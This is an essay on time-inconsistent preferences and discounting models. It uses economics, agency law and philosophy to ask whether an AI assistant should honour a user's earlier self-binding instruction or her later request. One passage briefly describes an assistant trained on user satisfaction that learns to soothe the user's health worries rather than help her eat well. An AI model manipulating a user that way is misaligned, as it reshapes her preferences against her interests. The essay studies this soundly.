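# Preferences that change over time, and which of a person's wishes an agent should serve

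## What it means for preferences to be inconsistent over time

People plan to do something and then, when the time comes, prefer not to, often without having learned anything new in between. Economists call a reversal without new information time-inconsistent. Research on the subject covers why such reversals happen and how common they are. They also create a practical problem for anyone who acts on another person's behalf. A trustee, a nurse with a patient's advance instructions, or a piece of software may have to act when the person's earlier instructions conflict with her present wishes.

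*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant must either refuse, overriding what she now plainly says she wants, or comply, making her earlier request useless in the situation it was meant for.

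Alice is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone or something acts. The assistant is the agent that acts for her, though a doctor, a bank or a relative could also fill that role. Alice when she gives the first instruction and Alice when she asks for fast food are two time slices, or selves. Each self is the same person at one moment, with the preferences she has then. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which gave economists their first formal theory of the problem, Strotz (1956) described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". Economists now routinely model a consumer as a series of selves who play a game against one another. The mathematics does not require anyone to believe that a person is literally many individuals. Talk of selves attaches a preference to a date, so a reader who thinks that Alice is one person throughout can still use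 it.

Alice's first request is a self-binding instruction, in which a principal tells an agent to disregard certain of the principal's own later instructions. The classical case is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and, if he begs for release, to tie him tighter. Strotz quotes those lines at the head of his paper. Most instructions are not self-binding. If Alice had merely asked for salads, her later request for a burger would simply replace that order. Her case is puzzling because she foresaw the second request and asked the agent to refuse it.

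### Three ways of weighing the future

The best-developed explanation of such reversals starts from how people discount, meaning how much less a benefit or cost counts for them the later it comes. The discount function D(t) gives the weight of a benefit or cost that is t days away. D(0) equals 1, so a benefit available now counts in full, and a benefit worth 100 on arrival is worth 100 × D(t) to someone who must wait t days for it.

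Paul Samuelson proposed the standard version, exponential discounting, in 1937. In his model, a person adds up the satisfaction of all future periods after multiplying each by the same factor, δ, for every period of delay, so satisfaction t periods away has the weight D(t) = δᵗ. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between the sum and their welfare (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, 2002). Economists still adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound interest.

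Psychologists arrived at a different function, hyperbolic discounting, in which D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) and a larger k means steeper discounting. The curve drops fast over the first days and then flattens, so the difference between today and tomorrow matters much more than the difference between day 100 and day 101. From 1975 onwards, the psychologist George Ainslie argued that this pattern underlies many problems of self-control. The formula is a special case, with α = γ = k, of the more general function (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), whose discount rate at delay t is γ/(1 + αt), which falls as t grows.

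Hyperbolas are awkward to work with, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, popularised a substitute called the quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, model. It gives the present a weight of 1 and the periods after it weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1. Every later period is discounted exponentially by δ and also multiplied once by β. The extra weight this leaves on the present is called present bias. When β equals 1, the model reduces to Samuelson's. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and Laibson applied it to one person's successive selves.

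A comparison of what one extra day costs brings out the difference. The parameters in the table are illustrative.

| Discount function | Weight at a delay of t days | Share of value kept when a benefit moves from today to tomorrow | Share kept when it moves from day 10 to day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | δᵗ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 today, then βδᵗ | 0.59 | 0.99 |

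Only in the exponential row do the two figures agree, and Strotz's result turns on exactly that.

### Strotz's result

Strotz imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over the years ahead in the way that seems best to her now. He concluded that if she can reconsider the plan later, she will generally not keep to it, even if everything has turned out just as she expected.

If time comes in whole days, let D(t) be the weight a person gives to consumption t days away. Today, the weight of day t + 1 relative to day t is D(t + 1)/D(t). Tomorrow, both days will be one day nearer, and the ratio will be D(t)/D(t − 1). She will still want to divide her consumption between those days as planned only if the two ratios are equal, and she will keep the whole plan only if they are equal for every t. Each day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, δ, so if D(0)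 = 1, then D(t) = δᵗ. Strotz used the calculus of variations to show, in continuous time, that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. His example is a man who, in 1956, divides consumption between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 he confirms the plan if the relative importance of the two years is the same to him as it was in 1956, and otherwise he changes it.

Whether a person's preferences stay consistent over time depends partly on whether the weight she gives a date depends only on how far away it is. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If he gives that day extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, and he keeps to his plan. If he weights the day by how many weeks away it is, the weight changes every week. A person can therefore weight different dates very irregularly and still be consistent, provided that she attaches the weights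 to the dates themselves.

Consistent preferences can also be imprudent. Someone with δ = 0.5 a day values a benefit ten days away at less than a thousandth of what it will be worth to her when it arrives. She will save nothing and look after nothing, but she will never break a plan, because she never plans to give up anything today for the sake of next week. Strotz acknowledged that his inconsistent "spendthrift" might behave more cautiously than a consistent person who discounts the future steeply enough.

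In these reversals, Strotz wrote, a person abandons yesterday's plan "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way", nor because he knows more. He applies the same discount function, but he now measures delays from a later date, so the same future dates get different relative weights.

### Two reversals worked through

Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.25 a day and can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 50/(1 + 2.5), or 14.3, to her and the larger one 100/(1 + 3.75), or 21.1, so she plans to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 50, while the larger one is five days away and worth 100/(1 + 1.25), or 44.4, so she takes the 50. Her preference switches on day 9, when each option is worth exactly 40.

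For any such pair, where a larger reward L comes g days after a smaller reward S, a person is indifferent between the two gS/(L − S) − 1/k days before the smaller reward arrives. Here that is 5 − 4 = 1 day. If k were below 0.2, the result would be negative, and she would choose the 100 even when the 50 was available immediately. No matter how large k was, she would never switch more than five days ahead. Hyperbolic discounting makes reversals possible, but whether one occurs also depends on the rewards and the gap between them.

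An exponential discounter facing the same choice compares 50 with 100 × δ⁵ on every day up to day 10, because any further delay reduces the value of both rewards by the same proportion. With δ = 0.9, she values the larger reward 18 per cent more than the smaller one from day 0 through day 10. With δ = 0.8, she prefers the 50 throughout.

The quasi-hyperbolic model produces the same kind of reversal with easier arithmetic. Suppose a visit to the gym takes effort valued at −6 on the day and brings well-being valued at 8 the day after, and let β be 1/2 and δ be 1. When a person plans the visit some days ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the model halves both. The visit is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1, and she intends to go. On the day itself, the model halves only the benefit, because the effort is now in the present. The visit is then worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, and she stays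 at home.

With the signs reversed, the example fits Alice. Fast food brings a pleasure of 6 tonight and a harm of 8 tomorrow. From a distance the meal is worth −1 to her, so she asks the assistant to refuse it. On the evening it is worth +2, so she asks for it. Nothing about the food or her health has changed between the two requests. How far real people's β falls below 1 has to be measured, and Frederick and colleagues found that estimates of discount rates in general vary enormously from study to study.

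### Naive and sophisticated

How much the gym-goer loses by her reversal depends on whether she expects it. Strotz distinguished people who do not recognise the conflict from people who do. He saw that those who recognise it may bind themselves in advance, or choose the best plan they will actually carry out.

The modern terms come from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Lecture slides from Duke University, *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), put O'Donoghue and Rabin's definitions in terms of β. A time-consistent person has β = 1. A naive person has β below 1 and wrongly believes that from tomorrow on she will discount exponentially. A sophisticated person also has β below 1, but knows that she will have the same present bias in every later period. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) explain in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*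 that, in formal models, the sophisticated person's beliefs about her later choices are correct, and each self chooses what is best for it given what later selves will do. Some economists also allow for partial naivety, in which a person expects to be biased later but underestimates by how much.

On Sunday the naive gym-goer plans to go on Monday. On Monday she puts it off to Tuesday, which looks like a good plan for the same reason Monday did, and she keeps putting it off indefinitely. The sophisticated gym-goer knows on Sunday that she will not go. Since the visit is worth +1 to her as judged on Sunday, she would give up anything worth less than 1 to make sure she goes. She could agree to pay a friend a forfeit worth more than 2, due immediately if she stays at home. The agreement would get her to go, so she would never have to pay. This is a commitment device, an arrangement by which people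 restrict or penalise their own later choices.

Foresight does not always help, though. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied a person who must do something exactly once and chooses when, and found that the outcome depends on whether the effort or the reward is immediate. Suppose β is 1/2 again and a form takes 6 units of effort to fill in today, 8 tomorrow and 13 on the last possible day. The naive person trusts herself to do it tomorrow, so she compares 6 with half of 8 and postpones. Tomorrow she compares 8 with half of 13 and postpones again, so the form takes her 13 units. The sophisticated person foresees that if she waited, she would postpone again tomorrow, so she compares 6 with half of 13 and fills the form in today.

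In another example, a person can have a treat once, and it is worth 4 today, 7 tomorrow or 12 the day after. A time-consistent person waits for the 12. A present-biased person counts later rewards at half their value. If she is naive, she passes up the 4 today because she expects to wait for the 12, which now counts as 6. Tomorrow she prefers the 7 to half of 12 and takes it. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would take the 7 tomorrow. Half of 7 is less than 4, so she takes the 4 today and does worst of the three. O'Donoghue and Rabin call doing things too soon "preproperation". They prove that a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people when costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. Fast food is an immediate reward, so knowing about her own bias doesn't protect Alice unless she can also commit herself in advance.

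Alice's first instruction shows that she has some of this self-knowledge. If she were naive, she would not expect to make the requests, so she would see no reason to order that they be refused. Abbring and colleagues note that economists commonly draw this inference when they treat demand for commitment devices as evidence of sophisticated present bias.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

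It is tempting to diagnose inconsistency from choices made on a single day. If a person takes 100 now over 105 in a week, but prefers 105 in five weeks to 100 in four, surely she will change her mind when the four weeks are up? Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this does not follow without a further assumption, which most of the literature had made tacitly. His argument needs three choices between the same amounts:

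- The near choice: today she chooses between 100 today and 105 in a week.
- The distant choice: today she chooses between 100 in four weeks and 105 in five.
- The revisited choice: in four weeks she chooses between 100 on that day and 105 a week later.

Her preferences are stationary if the near choice and the distant choice agree, whatever the amounts and delays. Stationarity concerns only her preferences on a single day, and it means that her ranking depends on the time between the two payments, not on how far off the pair is. Her preferences are time invariant if the near choice and the revisited choice agree. She then judges payments by how long she must wait for them from the moment of judgement, not by their calendar dates. Her preferences are time consistent if the distant choice and the revisited choice agree, so that she ranks the same two dated payments the same way when the time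 comes.

On these definitions, any two of the properties imply the third. If the near choice matches both the distant choice and the revisited one, then the distant and revisited choices match each other, and the other two pairings work the same way. Strotz's model assumes time invariance, because its discount function always starts from the present. That is why departing from exponential discounting leads directly to broken plans in his model and in Laibson's.

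Without time invariance, this link no longer holds. One of Halevy's explanations for time-varying preferences is the risk that a promised payment will never arrive. Suppose a person does not discount for delay but fears that the payer will default. She does not know the daily risk of default, and her uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaged over that uncertainty, the chance that the promise survives t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.25, on day 0 she values the smaller reward at 14.3 and the larger at 21.1, just as the hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example does. But if the payer has not defaulted by day 10, she has reason to trust him more, and her estimate of the chance that he will last another five days rises from 0.44 to 0.74. The reward of 100 is then worth 73.7 to her, more than the 50 she could take immediately, so she waits as planned.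 Two people can therefore have the same discount curve on the same day even though only one of them later goes back on the plan.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not on two days running. She had none yesterday and wants one today. She also knows that she will drink wine nine days from now, so she prefers to have none on day 10. Her preferences are not stationary, yet she and her later self agree about day 10. Schwarz objects that time invariance fails here even though her tastes have not changed and only the surrounding days differ. He concludes that Halevy's framework assumes that the value of a thing on one day does not depend on what comes before and after it, which Halevy denies. Schwarz seems to be right that time invariance requires more than unchanged tastes, but the logical relation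 between stationarity, time invariance and time consistency still holds. On either account, the way to find out whether a person is inconsistent is to ask her again later.

Even then the answers need interpretation, because Halevy's properties concern how a person ranks options, and he leaves aside the thinking behind the rankings. If the rent falls due in week four and a person who had meant to wait takes the 100, her choices violate time consistency in his sense, though she may only have been responding to an unexpected bill. The ordinary definition of time inconsistency excludes her case because it includes the condition "with nothing new learned". To apply that condition, one has to know why the later wish differs from the earlier one.

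### Five reasons for wanting something else

Carroll and colleagues leave open why Alice changed her mind. At least five different reasons could lead her to type the same request for fast food. A useful test is whether Alice, when she gave the instruction, would still have wanted the assistant to refuse if someone had fully described the later situation to her.

Alice may have new information or be in new circumstances. For example, her doctor may have called to say that the laboratory mixed up the samples and her diet is fine, or she may be stranded at a motorway service station at midnight, having eaten nothing all day. If the earlier Alice had been told this, she would have made an exception herself. Her preferences are consistent, but she worded her instruction too broadly.

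*Discounting.* At dinner time, the pleasure is near and the harm is still distant. Alice knew earlier that this moment would come, and her earlier self would still say no. This is the central case of time inconsistency, and the only one of the five that the passage of time produces by itself. It requires a discount function that is not exponential. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and the expectation that one's tastes will change. They reserve "time preference" for favouring immediate satisfaction over delayed satisfaction for its own sake. A steep discount in the broad sense may therefore partly reflect a good forecast.

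A bodily or emotional state that passes in a few hours, such as hunger, misery or a craving for salt, can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose Alice is ravenous and asks for a meal she earlier wanted to avoid. Whether her request is inconsistent with her earlier wish depends on how she would have regarded the hunger beforehand. If she would have said "of course, if I'm that hungry, let me eat", then hunger is like any other circumstance, and her preferences are consistent. If she would have said that hunger was exactly what she wanted to guard against, then her earlier and later preferences conflict over the same meal in the same situation, which makes them inconsistent. Odysseus had this kind of inconsistency in mind when he asked for his pleading to be ignored, because he knew what the song would do to him. This differs from discounting because the state triggers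 the reversal, not the nearness of the reward, so a hungry person might also choose badly when ordering food for next week.

*Changed tastes or values.* Over a year, Alice has come to think that she would rather eat what she likes and accept the consequences. She has learned no new fact, and her earlier self would object, so her case fits the definition. It differs from the gym-goer's because the change does not come and go as temptation approaches and recedes, and setting β to 1 would not undo it. Strotz separated unexpected changes of taste from the reversals he was explaining, and it seems sensible to follow him and treat such a change as an inconsistency in the wide sense that does not come from discounting. How the change came about may also matter. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns that soothing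 her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. Their formal models combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single changing "cognitive state", which is mathematically convenient, but the models do not themselves distinguish between the effects of a doctor's phone call, hunger and a change in values.

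*Lost capacity.* Alice has developed dementia, or is delirious with fever. She can say what she wants but can no longer understand what the choice involves or weigh its consequences. The other four cases explain why a wish has changed, whereas capacity affects the standing of a wish, whether or not it has changed. Loss of capacity is not itself a form of time inconsistency, since a person can lose capacity and still want what she always wanted, or keep it and reverse her wishes every evening. When lost capacity does lead to a reversal, the earlier and later wishes conflict as sharply as in any other case, but a discount function cannot determine whether the later wish still counts as a decision.

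## The view that the latest wish governs

If Alice is competent when she asks for fast food, the simplest answer is that her assistant should order it. On this view, a principal's instructions, including any instruction to ignore her later ones, stand only until she changes them. People who hold this view can grant that Alice judged better in the morning than she does at dinner time, but they deny that this entitles the assistant to overrule her.

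One argument for the view is that the assistant can get consent only from the Alice who wants fast food now. She can explain what she meant by "unhealthy", agree to wait half an hour, or object to how the assistant is treating her. If the assistant enforces her earlier instruction, it overrides her present objection on the authority of an earlier Alice it can no longer consult.

The later self also usually knows more, because she remembers most of what the earlier self knew and has learned what has happened since. This matters even to an agent that cannot see what she has learned. In the earlier fast-food example, a future meal is worth −1 to Alice when she gives her instruction. If she knew the meal was harmless, only the halved pleasure would count, and she would value it at +3. Suppose a share p of her later requests follow such news and the rest come from temptation. To the earlier Alice,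 obeying every request is worth 3p − (1 − p) per request on average, and refusing every request is worth 0. Obeying is better by her own standards whenever p is more than a quarter.

Alice gave her instruction because she expected temptation, which is evidence that p is low. The assistant may also be able to ask why she has changed her mind. The argument from knowledge is therefore much stronger for ordinary instructions, given with no particular reversal in mind, than for self-binding ones.

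A third argument is that an agent allowed to overrule its principal must also decide when to do so, and a dishonest agent can decide in its own favour. For example, an elderly man might give a carer control of his money and ask her to ignore his later complaints. If he then complains that she is stealing, she can say that he told her to ignore such complaints. If she had to obey his latest instruction, he could end the arrangement by telling her to stop.

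### How agency law treats a change of mind

The common law of agency, which governs brokers, lawyers and others who act for someone else, largely follows the latest wish. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". Under section 8.09, the agent must stay within the authority the principal has given and comply with all her lawful instructions, including interim instructions, which she gives after the work has begun.

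Section 8.09 does not rank conflicting lawful instructions, but the rules on authority favor the later one. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wishes him to act in that way. An earlier instruction is evidence of what the principal wishes now, but a clear new instruction is normally better evidence.

An agent can fail to follow the principal's latest wish by taking her latest words too literally, so he must still interpret what she tells him. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reproduces section 2.02, under which an agent may also do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as he reasonably understands them when he decides how to act. If she tells him to drive a package across the country, he may buy petrol at her expense. If he knows that she uses a phrase in an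 unusual sense, he should follow her sense. Otherwise he should read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context. Under section 3.09, his authority ends once he should conclude from the circumstances that she would no longer agree to what he is doing.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to, though she may owe damages for breaking her promise. Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's text allows this "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent", and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Alice's case is slightly different because she gives her assistant a contrary order without dismissing it. But a principal who can dismiss an agent at any time can also reappoint him on new terms immediately afterwards, so she can end his promise to resist her later orders if she is determined to.

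Sections 3.12 and 3.13 contain the exceptions, which protect someone other than the person who gave the authority. A borrower may give her lender, as security, the power to sell her shares if she fails to repay. Unless they agree otherwise, she cannot revoke this power, because it exists for the lender's benefit. Shareholders can also make some proxies irrevocable, which lets another person vote their shares even if they later object. The Delaware courts require such a proxy to use plain language and the proxyholder to have a sufficient interest. They reason that a shareholder who cannot end the arrangement has given up her means of overseeing it, so the proxyholder's interests are more likely to diverge from hers.

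Alice cannot use these exceptions to protect her diet. Section 3.12 requires that a power given as security benefit its holder or a third person, and her assistant has no stake in what she eats. Even if a power for Alice's own benefit did qualify, it would end under section 3.13 once she, as its beneficiary, surrendered it.

These rules presuppose a competent principal. Loss of capacity normally ends an agent's authority, though a written document such as a lasting power of attorney can preserve it. The rules apply to software only by analogy, because section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between persons.

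### Sugden's continuing person

The economist Robert Sugden has developed the fullest defence of letting people act on whatever they want at the time. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed a version of consumer sovereignty that does not require people to have coherent preferences. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he tested the idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who seems to need protection from himself.

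Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Later, before the draw, he can sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy, he likes risk and would rather have the ticket than £11. When he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket. Each mood is equally likely on each occasion, and he cannot predict which it will be. He is unhappy today, so he buys the ticket. If he is happy later, he sells it and ends up with £2 less than he started with and no ticket.

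Sugden gives the unhappy Joe a utility of 0 for never buying, 2 for keeping the ticket and −1 for buying and selling, and gives the happy Joe 0, −2 and −1. One way to judge what is best for Joe overall is to average the two selves' utilities, with a weight of α on the unhappy self and 1 − α on the happy one. Full freedom is then worth 2α − 1.5, a ban on selling back is worth 4α − 2, and a ban on buying is worth 0. Freedom is better than the ban on selling only if α is below a quarter, and better than the ban on buying only if α is above three quarters, so no value of α makes freedom best. Treating either self as the real Joe also leads to a ban.

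Sugden rejects both methods. He thinks of the continuing Joe as whoever Joe is at each moment. Joe bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell. Joe can admit that this cost him £2 and still regard both choices as his own.

This Joe values the opportunity to act on his preferences as he feels them. Sugden turns the idea into a dominance rule, under which an extra option has value unless some other option open at the same moment is at least as good on every preference Joe might have. Whatever his mood, buying and then selling is worse than never having bought. But once Joe owns the ticket, he can only keep it or sell it, and he might want either, so a ban on selling takes away something of value. A ban on buying does too, because when he first decides, he might want either to buy or to stay out. Full freedom therefore ranks above both bans. Sugden accepts the rule's awkward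 implication that an opportunity to bind oneself has zero value. If he is right about Alice too, an assistant's offer to refuse her future orders has no value to her.

Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, gives a more everyday case. A 30-year-old choosing a pension can see that a larger one is better for her without knowing whether at 70 she will want to spend it on a cruise, her own care or stray dogs. She leaves that decision to the person she will be. In the book, Sugden calls someone with this attitude a "continuing locus of responsibility", a definition quoted in *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism*, a review by the European think tank IREF.

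Alice's case is harder for Sugden than Joe's. The 2005 paper sets aside people who disavow some of their own future preferences, and a note suggests modelling them as players in a game against "an alien, transient self". In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a later reply to a critic, Sugden accepts that some people want outside constraints, for example against impulses to consume addictive products. He thinks such cases are exceptional, but concedes that his criterion may need amending for them. He is also writing about what governments should do, whereas Alice is instructing her own agent. His argument gives a good reason not to restrict Joe, who, unlike Alice, never asked for a restriction.

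### Hedden's time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden also denies that past plans have authority, but his argument does not rely on the same person persisting over time. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), he argues that what it is rational for someone to believe, want or do at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Her attitudes at other times matter to her decision only as other people's attitudes do. He calls this position time-slice rationality.

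Part of his case rests on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys Alice and builds two exact copies of her. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is Alice. If past intentions had authority of their own, each copy would have to settle that dispute before she knew whether Alice's resolution about fast food applied to her. It seems more plausible that each can decide based on what she now believes and wants.

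An old intention can still matter indirectly on Hedden's view. It may be evidence of what is wise, if the person formed it with a clear head, or she may already have acted on it, for example by filling the fridge with salad. Hedden does not think a sequence of choices that leaves someone worse off, such as Joe's, proves that either choice was irrational. He compares such sequences to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been.

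Hedden's theory concerns what Alice herself should do, and it does not imply that her agent should obey her latest wish. If the earlier Alice counts as another person, the assistant has accepted an instruction from one person and then received a contrary one from someone else, and it needs a further reason to prefer the second. The Alice who will feel ill tomorrow is another person in the same sense, and time-slice rationality alone does not entitle this evening's Alice to decide for her.

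### Self-binding and engineered temptation

An agent that always obeys the latest wish cannot hold anyone to an earlier one, as Odysseus's crew did when he begged to be untied. This is hardest on people who foresee that they will change their minds. It also gives outsiders a way to control the agent. If a delivery company learns that Alice tends to give in at ten at night, it can send her a discount then, and her assistant will place the order.

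Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, is less worried by sellers who cater to impulse. He imagines planning on a Friday to clean his patio the next day, then waking to sunshine and going to the seaside. A café owner there has seen the weather forecast and bought extra crab for sandwiches, expecting people to come on impulse. Sugden compares the café with a cinnamon-bun stand at Chicago's O'Hare airport, an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. The smell of baking draws in travellers who were on their way to buy fruit and yoghurt. Both businesses serve the customer's impulse rather than the earlier plan. Sugden argues that people who object only to the bun stand are presumably treating the plan as the customer's true preference, and he doubts that true preferences can generally be found.

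In his comparison, Sugden pays too little attention to where the impulse came from. The café owner predicted a wish that the sunshine would produce, while the bun seller spread the smell to produce one. Sugden dismisses this as "just a nudge". But a traveller can resent a seller's attempt to tempt her without believing that her plan for yoghurt expressed her true self. Alice can also complain that she had tried to arrange a defence in advance.

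Someone who holds the latest-wish view can answer that Alice does not need her assistant for this, because she can make a contract with somebody else. In the earlier example, the meal is worth +2 to her on the evening, so a forfeit of 3, payable at once, would stop her. If the forfeit fell due the next day, she would count it at half, so it would have to exceed 4. A forfeit can work better than a flat refusal. If her doctor has called and the meal is harmless, it is worth 6 to her, so she can eat it and pay the 3.

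A contract with a friend can solve some problems, but whether it works depends on the friend. He may let Alice off when she pleads, and they can cancel the contract whenever both agree. If he keeps the money she forfeits, he has a reason to hope she fails. Common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, so she may have to hand over a deposit in advance. He also has to find out what she ate, and her assistant, which has this information, won't tell him if she instructs it not to.

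Competition weakens such arrangements further. Sugden points out that in a market people can buy constraints and also ways out of them. He concludes that in some cases self-constraint works only if the law prohibits certain voluntary transactions. This damages the reply, but it also limits what Alice would gain from a stricter assistant, because she could order the same meal through another app. Contracts with third parties seem adequate for a single, visible task, such as delivering a manuscript by June, but they are much less adequate against a temptation that returns every evening and that sellers have an interest in strengthening.

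### What the assistant should do

On the latest-wish view, Alice's assistant should place the order. She has explicitly told it to disregard her first instruction, so it cannot claim that refusing serves what she really means. It may remind her of what she said and ask whether she is sure, because that leaves the decision with her. It should not stall or falsely tell her that the restaurant is closed. AI developers have adopted a broadly similar default, in which later messages usually supersede earlier ones.

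Her first instruction still applies except where she has withdrawn it. If she had typed only "get me something quick", the assistant should have looked for something quick and healthy. If it is unclear whether "disregard this" covers tonight or every night, the assistant can ask.

The view also affects what the assistant should tell Alice when she first asks it to refuse her later. If it simply agrees, she will rely on protection she does not have. It should tell her then that it can remind her later but will not refuse her, so that she still has time to arrange for someone else to do so.

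## The view that the earlier commitment governs

In Homer's story, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he signals to them to free him, and a reminder of his plan would not be enough to hold him back. They tighten the ropes, as he ordered earlier, until the ship has passed.

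Odysseus's plea gave the crew no reason to reconsider, because he had predicted it and told them how to respond. He had also relied on them to refuse, since if he had expected them to give in, he would have put wax in his own ears too and missed the song. Sugden's claim that the chance to bind oneself has no value is hard to accept here, because Odysseus could hear the song and survive only if the crew restrained him.

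Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the story of Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) and the Sirens the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling asked which self a friend should side with when someone asks the friend to restrain him later, but then tells the friend to forget the promise.

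Schelling thought that people usually know which of a person's wishes to serve. If a man hands over his car keys while sober and demands them back when drunk, his friend sides with the sober self, to whom she will have to explain herself the next day. In another case, a patient who is allergic to anaesthetics signs a witnessed request that the surgeons carry on however much he begs them to stop. Schelling expects the surgeons to carry on and the patient to be grateful once the pain is over.

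Schelling also argued that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. Someone who can make enforceable promises to other people can achieve more, because they can count on her. But the law does not recognise a vow, a promise that a person makes to herself. In America, for example, a guest at a residential weight-loss clinic cannot authorise the managers to keep her there once she asks to leave. Schelling considered this a gap in the law, but he was unsure whether a wise society would fill it.

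According to Schelling, Elster observed that usually one self plans ahead to restrain the other, which thinks only about the episode at hand. Elster suggested treating the planner as the authentic self, and so as the one who deserves help. By this test, the crew were right to follow Odysseus's earlier order, and Alice's assistant should honor her earlier request that it refuse.

### Resolute choice

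The ropes would have held Odysseus even if his earlier decision had given him no reason to keep to it. Several philosophers argue that a past decision can give a person such a reason, even when nothing restrains her. If they are right, an assistant that refuses Alice's order is holding her to something she already has reason to do.

Edward McClennen defended one such theory, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, contrasts it with naive choice, which he calls myopic, and sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser arranges things in advance so that she will not give in to temptation, while a resolute chooser keeps to her plan without such arrangements.

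The gym example shows what each of them gains. The effort is −6 on Monday, the benefit is 8 on Tuesday, and β is 1/2. Suppose that on Sunday a trainer offers to fetch her on Monday and accept no excuses, for a fee that costs her 1 on Monday.

| Chooser | What she does | Value as judged on Sunday | Value as judged on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to go, then stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Hires the trainer and goes | +½ | −3 |
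| Resolute | Goes without the trainer | +1 | −2 |

The resolute gym-goer makes the same visit as the sophisticated one and saves the trainer's fee, so she does better by the standards of both days. But on Monday, with no trainer at the door, she would do even better by that day's standards if she stayed at home. McClennen looked for a fair bargain between a person's successive selves. In this case, Sunday's self might agree not to hire the trainer in return for Monday's self going to the gym. Michael Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the self who made the bargain is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it.

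Standard decision theory evaluates each choice by the chooser's present preferences, so it cannot recommend the gym on Monday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that being rational means deliberating in whatever way best serves one's concerns. Someone who picks the best action at every moment can end up worse off than someone who can stick to a good plan. If so, sticking to the plan is rational even when she would prefer to drop it.

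This supports Alice's plan better than it supports her instruction. If she were resolute, she would not need anyone to refuse her. Like Odysseus, she made the sophisticated choice when she gave her assistant the instruction, presumably because she doubted her resolve.

### Plans and resolutions

Bratman starts from the role of plans, which let a person settle questions in advance so that she can organise her week and cooperate with others without deciding everything again each time. In his example, someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party that evening. She knows that at the party she will think it a good idea to drink more, and that she would regret it the next day. Drinking more would break her plan, but if she stops at one she acts against what she then thinks best, which looks like a failure to govern herself.

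Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her own life over time. If she does, the resolution she made that morning gives her another reason to stop, which may be enough to change her mind at the party about what is best. He compares her to people who act together, such as the generations who build a cathedral. The builders intend their work to fit with what others have done and will do, and a planner's intentions at different times fit together in a similar way.

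He adds what the encyclopedia calls a no-regret condition: a person should consider how she will see her choice when the plan is complete. The gym-goer's plan ends on Tuesday, when she feels the benefit. If she would then be glad she had gone, and sorry if she had stayed at home, the theory supports going. She may still drop the plan if something else she cares about matters more to her on the day.

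In Bratman's view, Odysseus manages his behaviour over time but does not govern himself over time, because the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing. The same seems true of Alice if her assistant's refusal is all that stops her. Bratman's theory can explain why she should keep her resolution, but an assistant cannot give her self-government by enforcing it. The assistant would come closer by reminding her of the resolution and leaving the decision to her.

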